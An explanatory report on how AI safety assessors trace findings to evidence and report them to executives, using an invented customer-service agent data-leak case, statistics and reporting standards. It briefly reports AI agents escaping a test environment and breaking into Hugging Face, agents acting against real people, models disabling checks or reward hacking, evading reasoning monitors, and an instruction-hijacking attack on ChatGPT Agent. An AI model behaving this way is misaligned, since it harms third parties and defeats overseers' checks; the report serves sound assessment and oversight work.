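# Reporting AI safety findings to executives: evidence, repair priorities, disclosure and assessor integrity

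## What an AI safety assessment is and who reads its findings

An AI safety assessment is a structured examination of an AI system or the company behind it, to find out whether the system could cause serious harm and whether the protections against that harm work. The person or organisation that carries it out is the assessor, and the company that builds the system is the developer. An assessment produces findings, which are specific conclusions backed by recorded evidence, for instance that a chatbot's filter against weapons questions misses the same questions when they are asked in another language. Most of the people who must act on findings (managers, directors, officials, buyers) did not run the tests and could not repeat them.

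Terms for AI safety work don't yet have settled meanings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation operating it, "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. They reserve "audit" for rigorous work by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, and wrote that such audits of the most advanced ("frontier") developers did not yet exist. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow their terms from accounting. They say an audit examines outcomes, usually after a system's release, while "assurance" also examines the process that led to those outcomes and continues throughout development. Because these definitions differ, a director who receives a report labelled an "audit"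 still has to ask what the assessor did.

### What assessors examine

More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for outside examination of AI systems, serious incidents and companies' own practices. Examinations of AI systems divide into tests of what a model can do and tests of the safeguards that restrain it.

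A capability test measures what a model can do, usually in a field where skill is dangerous, such as hacking or biology. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes methods used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department, and was written before the institute took its present name in February 2025. The methods include question sets that software grades automatically, tasks in which a model gets tools and must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer, and studies that compare people using AI with people using ordinary aids such as internet search. The institute warned against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone.

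For its latest published result, AISI built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, and told AI models to take control of the network's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and had no human defenders watching the network, so the test does not measure what an ordinary user could get the public product to do. It also does not show the upper limit of the models' skill, since AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. Assessors call trying to get the best performance from a model "elicitation".

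In a test of safeguards, assessors leave the system's protections on and check whether they work. The protections may be trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or limits on which tools the system can use. A 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual order. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the developer adds protections, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

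Many safeguard tests use adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for any way through. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. They at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker. Then they combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. A less persistent team would have stopped at the first judgement and reported nothing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, so failing to find a way in is much weaker evidence than finding one.

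An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In summer 2026 OpenAI's internal agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Assessors can also have incidents themselves, as AISI did when AI agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then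 paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

An audit of a company's practices examines the organisation rather than the model. It checks who can stop a release, whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts, and whether the company follows its own safety policy. One METR employee did part of this work in March 2026, spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such work is still uncommon. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted in February that there were no standardised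 external audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. However, an Illinois law now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

### Who does the work, and for what purpose

Developers' own staff test their models first. They know the system best and can see things no outsider sees. But their employer wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early.

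Outside assessors include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, and the consulting firm Accenture. Most have the same access as an ordinary user, but a few see models before release or go inside the company that develops them. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can also draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack, but they often still need the developer's consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies might keep new models from AISI, the British institute.

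The Frontier Model Forum identifies three purposes for which developers bring in outside assessors. *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun a test, review whether its design measures the right thing, or look for weak steps in the whole argument from results to release decision. *Robustness* means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses, such as red teaming. *Supplementation* means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as a biologist who helps design a test for the internal team.

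Each purpose leaves something out. A reviewer who studies only a test's design will miss a bug in the code that ran it. One who reads the complete safety argument sees how the documents describe the protections, which may differ from how they operate. An assessor with independent methods can catch both problems if the methods are good, but the forum concedes that their quality varies. An outsider brought in for supplementation may never judge the developer's claims. An executive who reads that "external experts took part in testing" therefore learns very little unless the report also states their role.

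A single programme can mix all three. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company, and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, which is close to confirmation. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this, which calls for independent methods. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is mostly supplementation, although Goodfire will publish its findings.

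### An invented example and its readers

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer has built a customer-service agent and licenses it to other businesses. The agent is an AI system that answers questions about orders and bills and can look up customer records. It should show customers only their own records. An assessor runs 200 adversarial trials on a copy of the system filled with dummy records, each time posing as a customer who wants to see somebody else's data. In 6 trials (3%), the agent reveals another customer's record.

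To decide what to change, the engineers need the six conversations word for word and the agent's lookups in each, because a percentage is of almost no use for that. Ideally they would also have the 194 failed attempts, since comparing them with the six may show which step let the data out.

The executives decide whether to keep the agent on sale, restrict it or withdraw it until the engineers have fixed it, and how much money and time to spend on the fix. They need to know how bad a leak would be, how easily a real attacker could cause one, and what each option costs. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings like this one and overseeing the response.

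Directors decide whether management's response to a finding is good enough and whether the company can accept the risk that remains. They rarely choose the fix, but they may have to step in when a serious finding has gone unresolved. Regulators judge whether the company has met its legal duties and decide whether to intervene, but Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well the protections work.

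Businesses that license the agent must decide whether to connect it to live customer records, and few could run 200 competent attacks of their own. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible outside assessment would save these buyers from having to test the agent themselves, and would give insurers a basis for setting prices. The public has the least detail but must still decide which services to trust with personal data and what to ask of lawmakers. Some members of the public must also act on findings about products they never bought. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, whether or not they used OpenAI's models.

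### From the record to publication

In the invented case, the assessor records the messages, the agent's replies, the lookups and the system version for every trial. From these records, the assessor concludes that an attacker posing as a customer can obtain another customer's data. Somebody ranks the finding against everything else on the repair list. The executive report, written for managers and directors who make decisions but do not test, summarizes the finding in a few lines. Engineers make the repair, and the same assessor or a different one attacks the repaired agent in a retest. Finally, the developer or the assessor publishes some account of what happened. In real cases, outsiders often cannot see the later stages. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of 179 significant-risk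 findings.

Each time the findings are passed on, the text gets shorter and the reader is further removed from the test. An executive who sees "6 of 200" cannot tell from that figure whether the assessor counted correctly, whether the six leaks were six different problems or one problem repeated, or whether the attacks were any good. Readers outside the company can verify even less. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets outsiders establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld the bad results.

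Part of the remedy is traceability, which means that a reader with the right access can follow a statement in a report back to the records that support it. This helps even executives who can't interpret the logs themselves, because they can send someone who can. Brundage and colleagues call for documentation complete enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results.

However, traceability only lets readers check what is in the record. Suppose the assessor of the customer-service agent had run 260 trials, discarded the 60 most damaging and carefully filed the rest. Every sentence in the report would trace back to a genuine transcript, but the report would still mislead. So would a report from an assessor who tried only easy attacks, or who stopped early to please the client. The reader's only protection against this is the assessor's integrity, meaning the willingness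 to report what weakens the result or displeases whoever is paying.

In AISI's work on Zero Energy, for example, a mistake in the network's router settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which gave them an easier start than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the mistake alongside its finding that the models had succeeded in every completed run. Readers could not have inferred the mistake from that finding alone. No common rule made such disclosure routine. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in autumn 2026 said that no standards determine what an assessor's report includes or leaves out.

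## Tracing each finding to its evidence

Suppose the executive report on the customer-service agent says, "In testing, the agent disclosed another customer's record in 3% of hostile attempts." That claim comes from a finding in the technical report, which is based on a result calculated from 200 scored trials. Each score is based on a transcript of what the agent did. The transcripts mean little unless the reader also knows which version of the agent produced them, with what settings and tools, and who or what scored them. If any of these links is missing, the reader has to take the assessor's word for the number.

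### From the sentence to the scores

A reference number beside a sentence is enough to connect the sentence to the finding it reports. Without one, an editor who shortens the sentence to "the agent leaks data 3% of the time" has nothing to check the new wording against. That wording is false because it implies a rate for ordinary use, and no ordinary customers took part in the test.

A finding has to make clear what the test measured. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude Opus 4 model included a score on 33 unpublished "bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers could not tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to reason and plan. A single sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would have made this clear.

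Findings are calculated from test results, so the assessor has to record the numerator, the denominator and the rule for combining trials. For example, if an assessor runs 40 attack scripts five times each, and six of the scripts each produce one leak, the agent has leaked in 3% of attempts, but 15% of the scripts have worked at least once. Both figures are correct, and a reader who gets only one of them will probably mistake it for the other.

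Scores on public tests have the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH" through five levels. MATH is a family of mathematics tests, the score comes from a composite index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, the test is a version called MATH-500, the questions are its advanced subset, and the measure is accuracy. Two people who quote different "MATH" scores for one model may be talking about different tests.

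The result in turn needs a list of every trial and its score, including any trials the assessor left out and why. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), calls for the number of questions used, the number in the full test and how the assessor chose which to use. In July 2026 the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union issued *Best Practice*, guidance for outside assessors, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It also calls for a label on each run showing whether the run was for debugging, development or the final score. If the assessor of the customer-service agent made a dozen runs just to check that the test software worked, and nobody labelled them, someone could later count or drop them to get the result they wanted.

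The International Network also warns assessors against refining their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, calling this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". A prompt fitted to particular questions will do better on those questions than on new ones. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refinement and reporting results only on the rest.

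Finally, the list of scores has to come with the scoring rule, since the choice of rule can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring established practice. But a reader of that report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

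### Transcripts and the system that produced them

A transcript has to include more than the conversation. The International Network asks assessors to keep the model's inputs, its outputs and its interactions with the surrounding software. Language models sometimes make things up, so the customer-service agent might give an attacker an invented name and address, which would look just like a leak in the conversation. Assessors can tell whether the agent retrieved one of the dummy records only by comparing those records with the log of its lookups.

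Transcripts also show when a model has earned a score in a way the assessor did not intend. The network's examples include a model that searches for the answers online and one that disables the check it is failing. A score can understate a model's ability too, and this is just as easy to miss, because a refusal or a misread instruction looks the same as lack of ability in a table of scores.

Each transcript then needs a record of the system that produced it. The network's list includes the model version, the company that served the model, the prompt templates, the scoring set-up and the "commit hash", a code that identifies one exact state of the test software. It also includes settings such as "temperature", which controls how random replies are, and whether safeguards were on. The serving company matters because the same model may have materially different abilities on different hosts,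 for example if one limits how much text it can take in. In a report on an unreleased model, SecureBio identified the system fairly precisely, as the more recent of two pre-release checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) run at the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

If a finding doesn't state which version was tested, the engineers repairing the customer-service agent could spend a week looking for a fault that the current version doesn't have. After the repair, nobody could tell whether a better result came from the repair or from an unrelated model update. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state whether the tested version is identical to the released one and, if it isn't, to estimate how the two differ in ability. Assessors have to record these details during the test, because their access often ends with it.

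### Checking an AI grader

Assessors often use another AI model to score transcripts, because people can score 200 by hand but not 200,000. The grading model has its own version and instructions and makes its own errors, so the assessor has to keep its logs too. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the grading model and any modifications, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its scores with those of human experts. They cite research in which AI graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably.

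In the customer-service example, an AI grader read all 200 transcripts and marked seven as leaks. Two members of the assessor's team then read all 200. They confirmed five of the seven and rejected the other two, in which the agent had invented a record. They also found one leak the grader had missed, where the agent mentioned another customer's address while apologising for a late delivery, so the correct total is six.

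The grader and the humans agreed on 197 of 200 transcripts, or 98.5%. This sounds excellent, but a useless grader that marked every transcript as safe would have agreed with the humans on 194, or 97%. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

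Given how often the grader and the humans each recorded a leak, they would agree on about 93.7% of transcripts by chance. Kappa is then (0.985 − 0.937) / (1 − 0.937), or about 0.76, compared with zero for the useless grader.

When there are too many transcripts to read them all, people have to check a sample. The International Network asks for a representative one, and in STREAM's model answer, three microbiologists regrade a random 10% of 1,920 answers. A random sample isn't enough for rare events. A random 10% of the customer-service transcripts would be 20 conversations, with a 53% chance of containing none of the six leaks. It would be better to read every transcript the grader flagged, plus a random sample of those it passed.

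### What 6 leaks in 200 trials can support

The observed rate is 6/200, or 3%. If the assessor ran another 200 trials of the same kind, the count might well be 3 or 10, so the report should give a range as well. A standard choice for small percentages is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

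For p = 0.03 and n = 200, this becomes (0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192, which gives 0.0138 and 0.0639, or a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If assessors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4%. It fails when a test finds no leaks. For 0 leaks in 200 trials, it gives 0% to 0%, as if the assessor had proved the agent safe. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 1.9%.

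Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of producing a leak. The assessor in the example ran 200 different scripts once each, so independence is a tolerable approximation. If the assessor had instead run 20 scripts ten times each, and one script had produced all six leaks, the evidence would be closer to 1 success in 20 than to 6 in 200. The Wilson interval for 1 in 20 runs from 0.9% to 24%. For such cases, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose statistical models that separate the different sources of variation and estimate how hard each test item is. NIST illustrated the approach with results from 22 AI models on three public tests, and reports that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

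No formula corrects for the choice of scripts. In the example, 37 of the 200 scripts included another customer's order number, and all six leaks came from those 37. Their leak rate is 16%, with an interval from about 8% to 31%. An attacker who knew the trick would succeed at roughly this rate, and writing more scripts of this kind would have raised the overall rate above 3%. But the assessor noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in new trials before anyone relies on it.

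### What turns a result into a finding

A result such as a leak rate becomes a finding only when the assessor compares it with a standard and explains why it matters. Government auditors have a fixed structure for this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the rules in *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The current edition covers performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. Private AI assessors can borrow from it, though it wasn't written for them.

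GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* tells auditors to develop four elements of a finding: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, defines the criteria as what is required, desired or achievable, the condition as the situation that exists, and the effect as the actual or potential consequences. The cause is the reason the condition falls short of the criteria. GAO also expects auditors to gather "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their conclusions.

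The customer-service agent has a clear criterion, because it is supposed to show customers only their own records. Tests of dangerous capabilities often lack such a clear criterion. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which shows improvement but not whether the scores are worrying. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to set such a comparison in advance by stating which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

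The condition is also less definite than in most government audits. An auditor can establish that an office paid an invoice twice, while an AI assessor usually establishes how often a behaviour occurs in one version of a system at one time. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing notes that recipients will have to recognise that many findings are only probabilistic.

Cause is the hardest element to carry over. NIST observes that the complexity of large models makes individual outputs harder to trace. In the example, the assessor can establish one cause by reading the code, which shows that the agent's lookup tool returns the record for any valid order number without checking who is asking. But the assessor can't say why the agent passed the record on in six conversations and refused in 31 others that used the same trick. It is better to write "not established" for that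 cause and list explanations that somebody could test than to offer a plausible story about the model "wanting to be helpful". Engineers who believe the story may rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the lookup tool as it was. GAO's rule allows for a cause that is not established, since auditors must develop each element only to the extent that it is relevant and necessary to the audit's objectives.

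Some AI tests are designed to measure cause and effect. For instance, a study that compares people working with and without AI can show that a chatbot improved their work. Graduate School USA would call this an "impact finding" because it concerns what a programme or intervention caused. The study may still not explain why the chatbot gave particular answers.

Here is a complete evidence entry for the invented finding, with invented file names and version numbers.

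| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding F-07 | A customer who quotes another customer's order number can obtain that customer's record from the agent. |
| Sentence it supports | Executive report, page 1: "In testing, the agent disclosed another customer's record in 3% of hostile attempts." |
| Criterion | Product specification, section 4: the agent shows customers only their own records. |
| Condition | 6 leaks in 200 trials (3%; 95% Wilson interval 1.4–6.4%). All six were among the 37 scripts that quoted another customer's order number. |
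| Cause | Established from code: the lookup tool does not check who is asking. Not established: why the agent disclosed the record in 6 of the 37 trials and refused in 31. |
| Effect | Potential exposure of names, addresses and order histories. The test used dummy records, so no real customer was affected. |
| Trials | 200 different scripts, one run each, 2–4 November. No exclusions. Twelve debugging runs, labelled and not counted. Scores in trials.csv. |
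| Transcripts | Messages, lookups and replies for all 200 trials, in folder F-07. Leaks in trials 23, 58, 91, 117, 160 and 184. |
| System | Agent 4.2.1, with the model version and hosting company listed in config.json. Temperature 0.7. Same instructions, filters and lookup tool as the public product. |
| Grading | AI grader, version and instructions in grader.json; logs kept. Two people read all 200 transcripts. Grader flagged 7: 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 leak missed. Kappa 0.76. |
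| Test software | Commit 8c41f2e. |
| Limits | English only. One run per script. The assessor noticed the order-number pattern after seeing the results and has not yet tested it on new scripts. |
| Responsibility | Names of the author and of a reviewer who recalculated the result from trials.csv; date of each signature. |

An executive needs only the first few rows. An engineer or a second assessor can use the rest to trace the sentence to trial 117 in a few minutes and see what the agent did.

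### What the reporting standards ask for

Several groups have tried to standardise such records. None of the five documents below is binding.

| Document | Tests it covers | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (2025) | Chemical and biological question sets | 28 items, from the threat being tested to the interpretation of results | Quality of the tests; red teaming; studies of human users |
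| Audit Cards (2025) | Any AI assessment | Six kinds of context, with justifications, assumptions and limitations | Ways to verify what assessors disclose |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Public test results | A path from each score to its source, with warnings about missing information | Decisions made before the test, unless published; pass marks |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Automated benchmarks | Practices for setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results | Other kinds of test |
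| *Best Practice* (July 2026) | Automated tests that already exist | Full logs, versions, settings, grader checks and uncertainty | Interpretation of results; red teaming; most questions specific to agents |

STREAM is the closest to a marking scheme. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Each item earns half a point for meeting a minimum level and one point for meeting the full level. Only what appears in the report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that a test's designers published elsewhere unless the report repeats them. A developer that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit if an independent body has seen it and vouches for it. A clear account of a badly designed test can earn full marks, because STREAM measures only the reporting.

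Audit Cards cover the circumstances of the assessment, which STREAM mostly leaves out. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to report who they are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They also ask assessors to state what would make the results obsolete. For the customer-service agent, that might be a new underlying model or any change to the lookup tool.

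Evaluation Cards need no new form because the software Ghosh and colleagues built collects results that are already published. It shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score, and warns readers when a score lacks the information needed to rerun the test, when documentation is thin, or when two sources disagree.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, wrote the draft of NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026, and the International Network was still citing the draft when it built on it in July. The network's own document is the most practical of the five on logs and settings, but it explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. An assessor could follow it fully and still give an executive a well-documented score with no indication of whether the score is alarming. STREAM covers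 interpretation by asking for an overall conclusion, the result that would have proved it wrong, any notable disagreements, and how much time the developer allowed for studying the results before release.

Only Audit Cards has a stated scope that covers the customer-service test, because the test consists of attacks on an agent and involves neither biology nor standard question sets. Its assessor would have to combine the context from Audit Cards with the record-keeping from the network's guidance, much of which the network says also applies to agents. This gap is serious because tests like this one are common.

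### How complete published reports are

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside assessors. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 for each of their six kinds of context and three principles, and the average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the assessors examined (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15). Only three included anything about how the assessors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those mostly described the people hired to provide human comparison scores. No report specified what would make its results obsolete. The scale is crude and the sample small, but the scores for access and integrity are so close to zero that reporting on both is almost certainly poor.

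Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks. Only eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, and only two on access.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and came out before the standard existed. For most tests, two researchers scored each report independently, resolved disagreements with a third, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, so developers could improve considerably by copying each other. No single report came close to that total on any one test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's best result was 5 of 19 applicable criteria. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement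 of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

Ghosh and colleagues studied a much larger set of results, 101,843 in all, covering 5,816 models and 635 tests. When they grouped the results by model, test and measure, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Results from tests of agents never included the plan and limits of the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Only 1.8% of model–test pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 sets of scores that could be compared directly between organisations, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

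These figures describe what reached the researchers' database, mostly from public leaderboards and shared test files. If a developer published a setting in a PDF and nobody copied it into the database, it would probably count as missing. The researchers also report that the typical test had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but their software found a descriptive card for only 211 of the 635 tests, so this figure partly reflects how much the software could find. The disagreement between organisations is harder to dismiss, although the threshold for disagreement ignores random variation between runs.

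In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on how they covered social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test), developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside sources on each topic and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, while a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. Developers' reporting on environmental costs also fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, though they had shown they could report them. This decline doesn't depend on the comparison with outside sources. One developer told the researchers that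 companies run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

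## Stating how far the evidence goes

An assessor can keep perfect records and still claim more than the records support. Suppose an editor reads that the customer-service agent disclosed another customer's record in 3% of hostile attempts, and rewrites this as "an attacker has only a 3% chance of success, so the risk is low". The 3% is correct, but a real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of getting at least one record. At the 16% rate for attempts that quote another customer's order number, ten attempts would give an 83% chance of a leak. Nobody at the company has decided how many leaked records it can tolerate, so the editor also has no basis for calling the risk "low".

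### Four statements that reports confuse

The editor went from what happened in a test to a judgement about risk without addressing what the agent can do or what it will do once customers use it. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence.

| Statement | For the customer-service agent | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model did X in the test | "The agent disclosed a record in 6 of 200 trials." | None beyond a complete record of the test |
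| The model can do X | "A customer can get another customer's record from the agent." | Checks that the successes were genuine; for a broader claim, successes on other tasks of the same kind |
| The model will do X in use | "Customers' records will leak." | How often real users and attackers try, what they try, and which safeguards the released product has |
| The risk from X is acceptable | "We can keep the agent on sale." | How bad the harm would be, what risk remains after repairs, and a limit from someone with the authority to accept it |

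Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. An assessor has to check the successes before using such a count to judge what a model can do. METR, for instance, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from unintended shortcuts ("reward hacking"), and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this case when it asks assessors to report which successes they disqualified and why.

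A model that can do something may still rarely do it. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. But the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. An ability may also be of little use to an attacker. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that one variant of the model found a way past some systems that screen synthetic DNA orders, but that a malicious person would find the method inconvenient.

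No test can show that a risk is acceptable, because that is a decision about how much harm to tolerate. Companies often make this decision in advance by setting a threshold, which then reduces a mixed result to a single label. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4o, a much older model. The model's voice was low risk, its text "marginally" crossed from low to medium, and the scorecard read "Medium". Samadi points out that people may repeat a label like this more readily than its qualification. Samadi also warns that if a report gives only the results with safeguards switched on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it. That mistake could be expensive for a business that licenses the model and adds its own filters.

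### Why "we did not find it" differs from "it is not there"

One confirmed leak proves that the tested version can leak. Clean trials can't rule out a leak, however many are run, but they are stronger evidence when the test was more likely to find the fault if it existed.

Suppose that 1 in every 500 possible attack scripts would make the agent leak. An assessor who tries 200 scripts at random has a 67% chance (0.998^200) of finding nothing, and so only a 33% chance of exposing the fault. If the assessor initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a fault existed, a clean result should lower that to 40%. If the test had a 95% chance of exposing the fault, a clean result should lower it to about 5%. After either test, the assessor could truthfully write "we found no leaks", and an executive could not tell the two reports apart without an estimate of how likely each test was to expose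 the fault.

OpenAI handled this distinction well when it first announced Astra's capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it wrote that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On September 1, after gathering more evidence, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. Saying in August that Astra had critical capabilities would have gone beyond the evidence, and saying only that OpenAI had not shown this would have been true but falsely reassuring.

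### Access and time

How likely a test is to find a fault depends partly on what the assessor can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, assessors can send the model questions and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access opens the internals fully. The paper combines these with information and time to propose three access levels:

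| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | Minimal: the model's standing instructions, broad facts about training data, yes-or-no statements about internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
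| AL2 | Grey-box: also retraining on the assessor's own data, and the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Substantial: also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: also full access to internal activity and to the safety filters | Comprehensive: also full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

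More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an assessor with black-box access will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour), even with the whole training dataset. Extensive internal documents are of little use to an assessor who has only three days to read them. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information from before January 2026. At that time, no outside assessor appeared to have had white-box access to a closed commercial model.

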